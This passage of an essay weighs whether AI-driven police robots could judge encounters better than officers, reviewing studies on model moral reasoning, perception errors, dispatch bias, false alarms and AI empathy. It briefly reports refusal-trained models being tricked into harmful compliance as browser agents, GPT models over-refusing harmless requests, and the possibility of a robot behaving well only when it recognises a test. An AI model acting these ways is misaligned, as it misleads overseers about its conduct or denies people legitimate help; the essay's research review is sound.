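So the reversal was modest, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet would still have won about two comparisons in five. The models also compared better with the public on the later tasks. Two were worse at weighing the features, but none differed clearly from the public in giving reasons or reaching conclusions, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was better at identifying what further information was needed. Models like these would probably have reasoned quite well about the man with the screwdriver once his sister had explained that he was deaf, but some might have been worse than an ordinary person at considering,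 without being prompted, whether he could hear.

The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five tasks. Perhaps moral philosophy is little help with everyday cases, or perhaps lay assessors can't tell when it helps. The assessors weren't very consistent with one another. In the second experiment, an average of 73% of those who compared the same two answers agreed with the majority. Each comparison had only about nine assessors, so this average would have been about 64% even if they had all tossed coins.

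Kilov and colleagues also chose the best of several human answers to each case, so the models were compared with better-than-average members of the public. The two experiments differed in more than their moral cues. For instance, the published cases may have been in the models' training data, while the new ones were not. The researchers deliberately left out legal and institutional questions to avoid confusing them with moral ones, but a police officer has to deal with all three at once.

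### Newer models do better, at least on paper

All six models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with human assessors on newer ones. Much of the same team has since run a different test on eight later models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) used AI to generate 1,000 cases, then added distractions, such as an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat about something else, to see whether a model would still list the same morally relevant features.

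To compare two lists, they used software that converts each list into a string of numbers and measures how similar the strings are, on a scale from −1 to 1. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. Lists for the same case with and without a distraction averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. In several conditions, the scores of a much smaller and weaker model fell to about the level for unrelated cases, so the test can detect failure.

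This is good evidence that irrelevant details rarely mislead newer models, but weaker evidence that the models notice what matters. The researchers acknowledge that a model could get a perfect score by producing the same generic list every time. That worry is probably overstated, because such a model would also have scored very highly on unrelated cases, and the tested models didn't. A bigger gap is that the researchers changed only irrelevant details, comparable to the brand of the screwdriver, and never a fact that mattered, comparable to the sister's phone call.

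A model that lists the right considerations may also still reach the wrong decision. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional material shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. The test on eight newer models used some of the same emotional stories, but the models only had to list features. A model might therefore recognise that the man could be deaf and still choose a harsher response because it had just processed a report of a stabbing.

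Zhu and Lazar are more optimistic. They re-examined MoReBench, a test that marks models' answers to hundreds of moral dilemmas against criteria written by philosophers. Leading models had scored only about 60% to 75%. When asked to write the criteria themselves, the best model covered 89% of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were narrower than the test's instructions allowed. Rewriting these criteria raised the average score from 70.9% to 89.3%.

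But AI models did most of the rewriting and marking, which Kilov, Lazar and colleagues elsewhere compare to students marking each other's homework. Llama 3.2 3B, a small and fairly old model, also covered 81% of the philosophers' points. A long list of sensible considerations probably covers most of what a philosopher would write, so this test may not separate good judgement from thoroughness.

Among the criteria that only one side had written, 371 of the models' and 55 of the philosophers' were about separating fact from assumption. This is encouraging for the screwdriver case, where an officer who thinks "he refused" has failed to separate the two. The philosophers more often raised consequences specific to a given case.

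In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Seth Lazar now thinks that spotting morally relevant features in written cases "basically seems solved", although he allows that his team's test may be too blunt. He also points out that anyone who summarises a real situation in under 500 words has already done almost all the work of spotting those features.

### What most tests leave out

A realistic test of the screwdriver case would let the robot look, listen, ask the dispatcher a question and change its mind. Hardly any tests are like this. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models, and found that:

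- 66 used fixed cases, and only two let the model act in a changing situation;
- five included anything other than text;
- three tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information;
- by their assessment, one made the model pick out the moral details from a raw stream of information.

All but one of the papers tested the model's verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer. Verdicts are a poor measure of how a robot would handle the man, because the right decision depends on what the robot finds out first. A model that always gives a verdict, however little it knows, could score well on most of these tests and still arrest him without asking why he hadn't answered.

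Lazar's group has since labelled 190 first-person video clips to test moral reasoning about what a camera records. Lazar declines to draw firm conclusions from them, and there is no human score for comparison. Early signs suggest that training on such clips improves the models' analysis, which would matter a great deal for robots.

### Whom should a robot help first?

A patrol robot might have to choose between staying with the man and going to a fight outside a bar. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, studied how language models make this kind of choice when told that they are controlling a robot. In this text-only study, they gave four models, all now old, nine scenarios about care, education and public services. In one, a hotel robot could evacuate either three wheelchair users or one. In another, a robot could give a rehabilitation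 session to either a chief executive or a homeless patient.

The models answered in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico, 57,600 times in all. Ng and Kasneci compared the answers with the Moral Machine survey about self-driving cars. In that survey, for example, Americans had a stronger preference than Japanese people for sparing the larger group. If a model also favoured the larger group more often in its American answers than in its Japanese ones, the researchers counted a match. They then calculated

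τ = (matches − mismatches) ÷ all comparisons, including ties.

A τ of 1 would mean that the models always ranked the countries as the survey did, and a τ of 0 would mean that matches and mismatches cancelled out. Overall, τ was 0.086. Telling a model which country it was in made no difference on average, and asking it to reason step by step as well made τ slightly negative. Adding examples of local attitudes raised τ to 0.319.

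Matching local opinion is a dubious goal for the police, though. On average, people in all four countries preferred to spare those of higher status, and a police robot would be worse if it accurately reproduced this preference. Ng and Kasneci use the survey to describe what people prefer and don't claim that robots should always follow those preferences.

The more worrying finding is how arbitrary the choices were. In the American scenarios about status, DeepSeek R1 chose the higher-status person about 3% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite about 90%. GPT-4o mostly put the homeless patient ahead of the chief executive, but it put a celebrity ahead of an ordinary traveller who also needed a new ticket. Two police forces could buy similar robots and find that one force's robots neglected homeless people while the other's favoured them, even though neither force had asked for this.

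Some of this could be an effect of the order of the options, because the larger group, the younger person and the higher-status person always came first. Ng and Kasneci subtracted a fixed amount from every result to allow for a preference for the first option, and their conclusions barely changed. But a fixed correction doesn't rule out a preference that varies between models or languages. To check for that, they would have had to swap the order of the options, which they leave to future work.

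### Misreading the scene

A robot that misperceives a situation will probably act wrongly, even if its moral reasoning is good. In November 2026 Google researchers released Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* includes a sample question about the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam measures whether a model can answer such questions, and slightly altered versions of them, correctly every time. Google is also inviting people to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong.

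A robot outside the shop may correctly see the man facing the lock one night and mistakenly see him facing the street on another. A single successful demonstration would not reveal this inconsistency.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, found errors of this kind. It pooled the results of four pairs of systems over 387 tasks. The models misread which way something was facing 117 times, misjudged size, distance or fit 137 times, and misidentified an object, person or role 181 times. Running them in a loop, so that they could work through a task in several steps, reduced each of these errors by about a fifth. The loop made almost no difference when models took things that overlapped in the picture to be lined up in space, which happened 102 times without it and 101 times with it. A robot that made this mistake could judge that a woman ten metres behind the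 man was within reach of his screwdriver.

These were puzzles rather than street scenes. A robot also has some advantages over a model looking at a photograph, since it can carry a distance sensor and move to get a better view. Models are improving quickly too, and Google reports significant progress on its exam in six months. But weaknesses remain, and *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found them consistently across models. For now, a robot that detects an apparent attack should check again before acting, if there is time.

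### Judging well and acting badly

Everything so far concerns what models perceive or say. Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, which is recognising and understanding reasons, from practical competence, which is acting on them. A person or a model can have either without the other. Snoswell and colleagues think that models' moral understanding already far exceeds their moral behaviour. They see this gap partly as an opportunity, because developers could use the understanding to train better behaviour.

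Snoswell and colleagues illustrate the gap with a 2024 study by Kumar and colleagues, which found that models trained to refuse harmful requests were easy to trick into complying when they were operating a web browser. MINT Lab describes a related gap between a model's general values and its particular judgements. Nunes and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 one questionnaire about abstract moral values and another about concrete cases. Within each questionnaire, the models were about as consistent as people. But the models' answers about abstract values accounted for at most 10% of the variation in their answers about concrete cases, compared with 17% to 38% for people. All these models are old, so current ones may do better.

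Gaps like these make an interview an unreliable way to decide whether to approve a police robot. A robot might explain correctly that nobody should rush at a man who may be deaf, and then rush at him because its task was to clear the doorway. Watching what it does would be better evidence, though a robot, like a human recruit, might recognise the test and behave well only for the examiner.

Models can also follow rules too readily. Lazar's team asked models to help people get round unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules when doing so would harm nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused almost as often as they did when refusal was clearly justified. Grok, xAI's model, made the opposite mistake and helped with nearly everything, including many obviously harmful requests. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the two kinds of request apart, but still not good at it. Lazar blames the way developers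 train models to comply, and suspects the models can recognise a bad rule. If a police force ordered its robots to bring in anyone carrying tools near a shop at night, an over-compliant robot might bring in a locksmith on his way home.

In another experiment, his team tested whether models are consistent in what they value. The researchers wrote sets of seven statements in which a good feature grew steadily, then had models choose between these and unrelated statements. A coherent model should choose a statement more often as its good feature grows. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for one model that had only been pretrained. The police equivalent would be a robot that consistently became readier to step in as the danger to a passer-by increased.

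Lazar doesn't expect these stated choices to predict what a model would do, and a police force shouldn't either. The force would need to watch the robot act in many rehearsals, some with a man who can't hear and others with a man who won't listen. Preferably, the robot wouldn't be able to tell that they were rehearsals.

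## Would machines make better police decisions than human officers?

A police force that rehearsed with robots would see both the robots and its officers make mistakes. One argument for police robots is therefore that their judgement only has to be better than that of the officers they would replace, even if it isn't good.

### Why a robot can afford to wait

In most of the United States, the law lets an officer shoot someone who moves as if to draw a gun, even if no gun is visible. An officer who waits to see the gun may have no time to respond. So if the man outside the shop reached into his jacket for his hearing aid, an officer might shoot him. A robot could wait to see what was in his hand, because the police would be risking only a machine as long as nobody else was in range.

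Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, has argued that robots could make better decisions than human soldiers in war because they don't have to shoot first to save themselves and don't feel fear, anger or a desire to avenge dead friends. Robots also don't get tired, unlike an officer at the end of a double shift.

The lawyer Yana Welinder argues in *Police Robots Could Reduce the Use of Deadly Force* that a robot can make a threat to the police less immediate. In 2014, for example, police in Albuquerque, New Mexico, used a robot to release chemical munitions in a motel room where a man had barricaded himself with a gun, and he surrendered. Officers in danger can also panic, which Scherer (2016), in *Op-ed*, thinks may be why a Minnesota officer killed Philando Castile at a traffic stop in July 2016. Hamilton and Shackelford (2025), in *Robocops to the Rescue?*, add that fewer face-to-face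 encounters would give officers fewer chances to misbehave.

Most of these benefits, though, come from keeping the officer at a distance, which doesn't require letting the robot decide anything. An officer steering a robot from a van can also wait to see what is in the man's hand. As the international politics blog Duck of Minerva points out, moving the operator away from the scene removes the pressure to shoot before being shot. The case for letting the machine decide therefore has to rest on the claim that it would be less tired, vengeful or prejudiced than the officer in the van.

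### How officers decide whether to shoot

Psychologists study prejudice in these decisions with a computer task. Participants see street scenes until one contains a man holding an object. They press one button to shoot if the object is a gun, and another to hold fire if it is a phone or a wallet.

The results depend partly on how much time people have. According to *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, people who must respond within 630 milliseconds tend to shoot unarmed Black targets more often than unarmed white ones. When they have 850 milliseconds, the bias tends to affect their speed instead, so they are faster to shoot armed Black targets than armed white ones, and slower to decide not to shoot when the target is unarmed and Black. The extra fifth of a second therefore seems to prevent some of the worst mistakes without removing the prejudice, which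 is a good reason to give officers more time.

In WFDD's *Are most people more likely to pull the trigger of a gun*, the psychologist Yara Mekawi describes a meta-analysis of 42 laboratory studies of this kind. Overall, people were quicker to shoot armed Black targets than armed white ones, and readier to shoot Black targets in general. But researchers disagree about which mistakes race causes. *Pulling away from the trigger* reports a large experiment that found no racial difference for unarmed targets, but participants failed to shoot armed white men more often than armed Black men. They had answered questions about race beforehand, which may have made them more careful.

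Many of these participants were students or other members of the public. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* compared police officers with civilians, using Arab and white targets. The roughly 440 participants made fewer errors and responded faster when an armed target was Arab than when he was white. The effect sizes, which divide the average difference by how much it varied between people, were 0.23 for errors and 0.34 for speed. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium, so the biases were real but fairly small. Participants responded by pressing buttons, whereas a real encounter also involves fear, a history and a person who can answer back.

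Good officers also know where to look. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, found that accurate decisions went with quick and precise attention to relevant details. When elite officers correctly shot an armed suspect, the share of their gaze on the object in his hand had risen from 18% to 71%. A robot may well do better here, because it can always keep one camera on the man's hand and another on his face. But it could track the screwdriver perfectly and still not realise that he hadn't heard.

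### How officers speak to drivers

Traffic stops are far more common than shootings. In *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect* (2017), Voigt, Camp and colleagues studied 981 stops that 245 officers made in Oakland, California, in April 2014. They developed software to measure how respectful the officers' words were in transcripts of the footage. White drivers were 57% more likely than Black drivers to hear the most respectful kinds of remark, such as an apology or a thank-you, according to Stanford Bio-X. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for the officer's race, the seriousness of the offence, and the location and outcome of the stop.

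PBS notes that Oakland's police had been under federal oversight for 14 years, so the city may not be typical. But the finding shows one way even a crude machine could do better than these officers. A robot with a fixed script would thank every driver in the same words. It could still treat drivers unfairly afterwards, for instance by calling for an officer more often when the driver was Black.

The study also shows that software can make policing fairer without taking decisions away from officers. Nobody could compare thousands of remarks by ear during a shift, but a department could use a program like this one to find the gap, then train its officers to close it.

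### Whether training improves officers

If training makes officers much better, robots should be compared with trained officers. The most encouraging evidence comes from Louisville, Kentucky, where the police introduced a de-escalation course one division at a time. The criminologist Robin Engel and colleagues reported in 2022 that uses of force fell by about 28% after the training, and injuries to members of the public by about 26%.

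Other evidence is weaker. In Edmonton, Canada, police officers used role-play to practise handling encounters with mentally ill people, at a cost of $120 per officer. *A Novel Training Program for Police Officers that Improves Interactions* reports lasting improvements in the officers' behaviour, and suggests that the training may also have reduced their use of force. But the evidence came from officers' own reports and surveys of their supervisors, the police service helped to pay for the research, and nobody asked the mentally ill people how the officers had treated them.

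More training doesn't always seem to help. *US law enforcement policy predictors of race-specific police fatalities during 2015–16* found a marginal association between extra training for new recruits and higher rates of killings by police. The data didn't record what the extra training covered, and it could have been mostly physical restraint, so the association isn't evidence that de-escalation training leads to more deaths. Departments that already had more violent encounters may also have trained their recruits for longer.

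### Police questions for language models

*Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested AI on police decisions more directly. The researchers extracted 8,348 entries from 1,602 official Korean police manuals and used them to write 75 questions and answers, 51 of them about investigations and only 13 about the first response to an incident. Three older models, without access to the manuals, had to answer as an officer preparing for a shift, when officers often think through the incidents they may face and look up the procedure.

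Lee and colleagues scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 15 qualities, as well as overall. These are some of the average scores:

| | Answers from the manuals | GPT-4 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.88 | 2.69 | 3.06 | 2.83 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.15 | 2.60 | 2.98 | 2.72 |
| Harmlessness | 4.11 | 3.80 | 4.10 | 3.82 |
| Readability | 3.80 | 3.59 | 3.84 | 3.57 |
| Emergency calls (overall score, three questions) | 3.33 | 2.33 | 2.89 | 1.89 |

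The models' answers were about as readable as the manuals but far less accurate. This is a bad combination because an officer in a hurry can easily miss an error in a clearly written answer. Some answers contained no factual errors but left out a step or warning that the officer needed to avoid an unlawful arrest.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage, though, because they answered without the police manual. Officers can consult it before a shift, and a police force would presumably give it to its robots too. The scores mostly show that these models hadn't memorised Korean police procedure, and a newer model with access to the documents might do much better. An AI judge also supplied many of the ratings, and it saw the manual's answer beside each response, which would favour answers that resembled the manual. On the five qualities that Lee and colleagues chose as most important,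 its ratings correlated only moderately with those of police experts, from 0.32 to 0.56. No working officers answered the questions, so nobody knows how they would have scored.

### Whether to send the police

*As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) was an early test of how AI models judge when to call the police. The researchers collected 928 short videos from Amazon Ring home cameras in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York, each showing one person near a home. Human annotators judged that 39% showed a theft or a break-in. The researchers gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet up to ten frames from each video and asked whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether someone should call the police.

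The models' answers about whether a crime was happening were inconsistent with their answers about whether to call the police. Gemini never answered that a crime was happening, but it recommended calling the police in about 45% of cases. When the video showed no crime, GPT-4 recommended calling them 12% of the time, Gemini 38% and Claude 43%, excluding the many cases in which GPT-4 refused to answer. In one video, a person waited at a door for someone to open it. GPT-4 answered that there was no crime, but when asked whether to call the police, it recommended doing so because of possible mail theft.

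Calling the police when no crime is happening isn't always inconsistent. Bittner's patrol officers spent most of their time on problems that weren't crimes, and a person on a doorstep might be lost or ill. But that would hardly explain calls in around 40% of these harmless videos. The models also seemed to respond to the neighbourhood, although they weren't told where the videos came from. After the researchers accounted for the activity, the time of day and other factors, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend the police where more of the residents were white. GPT-4 and Claude showed no clear effect of the person's skin tone, and Gemini was slightly less likely to recommend the police for darker-skinned people. An audit that checked only for harsher treatment of darker-skinned people would have missed the difference between neighbourhoods.

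Those models are long out of date. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, tested 11 newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models read transcripts of invented emergency calls and chose one of five priority levels, from no police response to an immediate specialist one. The researchers wrote two versions of each of 15 calls, changing only a detail such as the suspect's race, a person's sex or a sign that someone was Muslim. They presented the calls in English and Mandarin Chinese and collected 19,800 answers.

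Changing the detail moved the priority by an average of 0.015 of a level when a call described violence in progress, and by 0.207 when the call was ambiguous. All 34 cases in which a model shifted by at least half a level involved ambiguous calls. A call about a man with a screwdriver who may be a burglar or may be ill is ambiguous in this way. So these models were more prejudiced when the police would need judgement than when the right answer was obvious.

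The prejudice wasn't always in the expected direction. When a man left a bag at a subway station, nine of the 11 models gave the English call a higher priority if it indicated that he was Muslim. But when a man loitered near a monument, the same kind of detail made Claude lower the priority by 1.67 levels in English. In another English call, someone reported that a man had followed them home. Seven models treated this as less urgent if the caller described the man as Black, so the caller would have waited longer for help. Training against racial bias may have overcorrected these models.

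Human dispatchers also find unclear calls harder. Guey and colleagues cite an analysis of 515,155 calls in which dispatchers classified 93% of incidents in progress accurately, and 83% of others. The analysis compared dispatchers' labels with what officers later found. It didn't compare how different groups were treated, so it can't show whether the models were more prejudiced than the people they might replace.

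### Who shouted what

A robot also has to know what is happening in front of it. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) reports a test of video AI systems on 27 recordings from British police body cameras, 118 minutes in all. The systems had to list events, such as a search or the use of a Taser, and transcribe what people said. The recordings did not support 13.6% of the events listed by the best system, which was the researchers' own. That system also failed to identify correctly whether the speaker was an officer, a member of the public or someone else for 27.7% of remarks. For the worst system, the figures were 29.5% and 47.6%.

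The systems did worst on recordings full of shouting or crowd noise. The best system scored 63.1 out of 100 overall for detecting events, but only 49.7 on these recordings. The score penalises both missing events and reporting ones that didn't happen. If a system attributed a bystander's threat to the man with the screwdriver, a robot might respond to a threat he never made, and a court might later read in the record that he made it.

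The recordings were a hard test, since most came from news outlets and showed dramatic incidents. There were only 27, three of which were mostly shouting, and each system ran once. A robot at the scene could use several microphones to work out where a voice came from. Still, these were models from 2026, and Mustafa and Husain concluded that a person would have to check every output the police used.

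### Machines that play the suspect

In the main test in *DeEscalWild* (Hasan, Charu and colleagues, 2026), the AI plays the civilian rather than the officer, so that officers can eventually practise on it. The researchers collected 5,000 online videos, kept 1,500 tense encounters between police and civilians, and turned them into anonymous transcripts. They trained small models on most of these and tested them on 150 others. At each turn, a model was given what the real officer had said and had to produce the civilian's reply.

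Training made the replies much more lifelike. When an officer ordered someone to stop resisting, the untrained model generated a polite request for the officer to calm down, while the trained one generated a shouted demand to know why the officer was grabbing that person. On a realism scale from 0 to 100, the best small model's score rose from 35.4 to 62.1, while the much larger Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.4. Two human specialists also preferred the trained small model in 12 scenarios.

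None of this measures whether a machine could do the officer's job. An AI played the officer in one further simulation, but the researchers used the same model every time so that they could compare the simulated suspects. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that practising with these models improves officers' decisions or reduces force. The models are also limited for the screwdriver case, because they learned from what people said, and a man who hasn't heard the officer says nothing. An officer who practised only on fluent, angry suspects might be no better prepared for one who stays silent.

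### Why most alarms could be false

Even a very accurate machine can be wrong most times it raises an alarm. Suppose one person in 1,000 on a street is carrying a weapon, and a robot's detector raises an alarm for 95% of the people who are armed (its sensitivity) and 5% of the people who aren't (its false-alarm rate). These figures are invented, but a salesperson could truthfully call such a detector 95% accurate.

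If 100,000 people walk past, 100 of them are armed and the detector catches 95. But the other 99,900 people set off 4,995 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

95 ÷ (95 + 4,995) ≈ 0.019,

or about 2%. If officers stopped everyone the robot pointed out, they would stop more than 50 unarmed people for each armed one.

The same detector would be far more useful after an emergency call. Suppose half the people callers report as armed really are. Out of 1,000 such people, the detector would raise 475 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so 95% of its alarms would be right. Its alarms would be more reliable because a larger share of the people it checks are armed, even though its accuracy is the same. This is a strong reason to send a robot to a particular report rather than have it scan crowds, as Dubai's patrol vehicles can.

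A second look also helps, if its errors are independent of those in the first. Of the people who set off the first alarm on the street, about 90 armed and 250 unarmed would set off another, so about 27% of double alarms would be right. But errors often aren't independent. If the detector mistakes a folded umbrella for a rifle, it may well make the same mistake a second later, so the robot would need to look from another angle or use another kind of sensor.

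The same arithmetic applies to human officers, and one who treats every bulging pocket as a gun will nearly always be wrong. But an officer may look closely at a few dozen people in a shift, while a robot can check thousands, so even a modest error rate can lead to hundreds of mistaken stops.

Developers can reduce false alarms by making a detector more cautious, but it will then miss more real weapons. Domingos, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models*, found that surveillance models tend to classify scenes as normal and often miss crimes. They added a stage that checks for crime, which improved a combined measure of misses and false alarms by 11.8 percentage points on low-resolution footage. That gain may not carry over to an ordinary street, where crime is much rarer than in most test footage, so a system that flags crime more readily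 has far more chances to flag innocent people.

### How low is the bar?

In the draft paper *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?* (2016), Asaro argues that existing police practice would be a "terrifying low bar" for judging a robot, even one that made slightly fewer bad decisions than the average officer. Many American rules on force fall short of international standards, so a robot could follow them perfectly and still act badly. Some permit force just to make a person comply with a lawful order. Under such a rule, a robot might be allowed to use force on the man with the screwdriver only because he hadn't dropped it.

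Asaro also asks whose idea of a threat the robot should learn. In 1991, Los Angeles police officers beat Rodney King as he lay on the ground. At their trial, experts went through the video frame by frame and interpreted a movement of his ankle as a sign that he meant to get up and fight. A robot trained on that interpretation would treat a person's reaction to being hit as grounds for more force.

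The comparison is still useful even though the bar is low. If a robot would kill fewer people than the officers who now answer emergency calls, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths. The stronger objection is that a city may have more than two choices. It could buy robots, train its officers as Louisville did, tighten its rules on force, or send a medic. A robot that makes better decisions than untrained officers may make worse ones than trained officers, and the training might cost less.

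### Problems that fair encounters leave in place

A robot might treat everyone it met identically and still make policing less fair, because somebody has to decide where to send it. Asaro expected forces to send robots where past records showed the most crime. Suppose two districts have the same population, and 2% of people in each are breaking some minor law. The police send three-quarters of their robots to the first district, where the robots check 3,000 people and find 60 offenders. The remaining robots check 1,000 people in the second and find 20. If the chief uses these results to plan the next year, the first district will again get three-quarters of the robots, and its residents will be three times as likely to get caught for the same behaviour.

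Human patrols create the same loop. Robots could break it if the force chose some of their routes at random, which would show how much crime occurs in places officers seldom visit. They could also make it worse, since a force that could afford many more patrols might put most of them in the same district. Isaacs and colleagues warn that disparities in where police deploy robots may add to existing racial injustice.

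Identical robots also share their flaws. Suppose 30 officers in a force of 1,000 would mistake the deaf man's silence for defiance. He would probably meet one of the other 970. If the force replaced all its officers with copies of a robot that had this flaw, every robot he met would make that mistake. Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the question about calling the police. Each model changed its answer in no more than 10% of cases, but pairs of models disagreed in 30% to 77%, so the choice of supplier would have mattered a great deal. Buying from several suppliers would give only partial protection, since nine of Guey's 11 models made the same mistake about the abandoned bag.

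Defenders of robots can reply that a shared flaw is easier to find, because a police force can put one robot through the same rehearsal 10,000 times before buying the rest. This is perhaps the best advantage that robots have, but rehearsals, like simulators, can miss a flaw that nobody thought to test for. The first sign of such a flaw may be several injured people in different parts of the city.

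Distance can also make force easier to choose. Scherer compares police robots to military drones. Commanders hesitate to order an air strike in which a pilot could die, and the Stimson Center, an American think tank, warned in a 2014 report that drones might encourage missions that would otherwise not seem worth the risk. Scherer thought the Dallas police had acted reasonably in 2016 but feared that such methods could become routine. He proposes applying the same rules on lethal force whether or not an officer is present.

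The temptation may be greater with milder force, since tear gas or stun grenades could replace talking to someone as well as killing them. In Albuquerque, the robot's gas may have saved the man's life. But outside the shop, the same robot could end the encounter in a minute by gassing a confused man who would have put the screwdriver down when his sister arrived.

### The comparisons that are missing

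Nobody appears to have compared how police officers and current AI systems handle the same live encounters. Much of what such a test would need already exists. *A trans-disciplinary approach to assessing police responses to mental heath crisis* describes a 14-item scale for rating how safely an officer calms someone in a mental health crisis. Its developers tested it in five scenarios that officers acted out live. Researchers could run the same scenarios with an officer in the room, an officer speaking through a robot, and a robot acting by itself. The second condition is essential because, without it, a robot might appear to have better judgement when its only advantage was distance.

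Some smaller comparisons would be inexpensive to run. Working officers could answer Lee's 75 questions, with and without the manual, alongside current models under the same conditions. Dispatchers could read Guey's 15 pairs of calls. Experienced reviewers could work through the British body-camera footage under time pressure, since they presumably also mishear people and sometimes report events that didn't happen.

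A trial on real streets would be much harder. *Undertaking a randomised controlled trial in the police setting* describes a study that could serve as a model. Researchers randomly assigned 12 police stations in the north of England to either a one-day course on mental health or routine training. Although the course was compulsory, only 249 of the 360 officers put forward for it took part. Researchers could assign robots to stations in the same way, but they would need far more than 12 stations to detect a difference in deaths, because British police very rarely shoot anyone. They would have to rely on more common outcomes, such as arrests, injuries and complaints, and a robot that did better on those could still do worse in the rare encounter that ends in a death.

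## Can a machine show compassion?

We would learn little about whether a robot had treated anyone kindly by counting arrests, injuries and complaints. An officer can obey the law, hurt nobody and still treat a terrified man as a nuisance. Compassion involves noticing someone's suffering, understanding it, being moved by it, wanting to relieve it and acting. People can do some of these things without the others. For example, a bystander might feel awful for someone in distress but walk on.

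Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on "AI empathy", most of them about written replies to someone in distress. They cover the five parts very unevenly:

| Part of compassion | Outside the shop | What the experiments measure |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing suffering | Seeing that the man is frightened | Almost nothing, because the person has already described the problem |
| Understanding it | Working out that he can't hear and doesn't know why people are shouting | Whether a reply reflects what the person feels |
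| Being moved by it | Feeling upset on his account | Whether a reply sounds as if the writer shares the feeling |
| Wanting to relieve it | Wanting his fear to stop | Whether a reply sounds caring |
| Acting | Turning off the siren, fetching his sister | Comforting words, but no other help |

Researchers often use the word "empathy" for several different things. The psychologist Mark Davis, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, wants them to specify whether a message shows understanding, offers compassion or does something else.

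### How strangers rate the words

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, compared replies to ten short descriptions of personal experiences, half of them happy and half sad. GPT-4 wrote one set. For the first two experiments, ten ordinary people also wrote replies, and the researchers used those of the five whom a panel found most compassionate. For the other two, they used replies from five trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. In all, 556 other people scored the replies from 1 to 5 for compassion:

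| Experiment | Human writers | Did raters know who wrote what? | AI | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected ordinary people | No | 4.08 | 3.50 |
| 2 | Selected ordinary people | Half did | 4.06 | 3.60 |
| 3 | Crisis-line volunteers | Half did | 4.08 | 3.47 |
| 4 | Crisis-line volunteers | Yes | 3.91 | 3.41 |

Knowing the source reduced the AI's lead but didn't remove it. In the third experiment, the lead was 0.83 points among raters who didn't know and 0.38 among those who did.

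The crisis volunteers may have been at a disadvantage because they normally help people by telephone. Raters found their written replies no more compassionate than those of the selected ordinary people, so either their training adds little or its benefits don't show in writing. The raters were also judging replies meant to comfort someone else.

Studies in medicine suggest the same. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviews 15 studies that compared the two for empathy. A chatbot did better in 13 of them, and dermatologists did better in the other two. The researchers could combine the results of 13 studies, including one of the dermatology studies, and found a standardised mean difference of 0.87 in favour of AI.

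Like the effect sizes in the shooting experiments, this measures a gap against the usual spread of scores, which lets researchers combine studies that used different scales. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread, the chance that a random chatbot reply outscores a random human one is

Φ(0.87 ÷ √2) ≈ 0.73,

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. So the chatbot would win about 73% of the time. Howcroft and colleagues put the gap at roughly two points on a ten-point scale.

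Results varied widely around the average, from −0.99 in one of the dermatology studies to 2.08 for replies to patients' complaints, so the average is a poor guide to any particular setting, let alone a police one. In every study the raters judged text, and none of them was the patient who had asked the question. All but one study used an unvalidated measure of empathy, often a single question. Only two studies had professionals answer their own patients with the records in front of them. The AI did better in one and the dermatologists in the other.

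### Why the words do so well

Thornton (2026), in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, suggests that a language model's empathic replies benefit from averaging. When a crowd guesses the weight of a cow, the average is usually closer than most of the individual guesses because the errors cancel out. A language model has learned from a vast number of people comforting one another, so its replies may similarly lack the clumsiness of any one of them. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, suggest that models have learned a popular template, built from tactics such as paraphrasing the problem and validating the person's feelings.

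A template for compassionate replies may work best the first time a person hears it. Police officers meet some people in distress again and again, and someone who hears the same well-made sentences every month might come to find them insulting. Experiments based on one short exchange can't detect this.

The length of a reply also matters. In one study that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT's full replies to surgical patients beat the human ones, but its brief replies did not clearly do so. An officer talking to a confused man usually needs to be quick and brief.

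### The same words from a person or a machine

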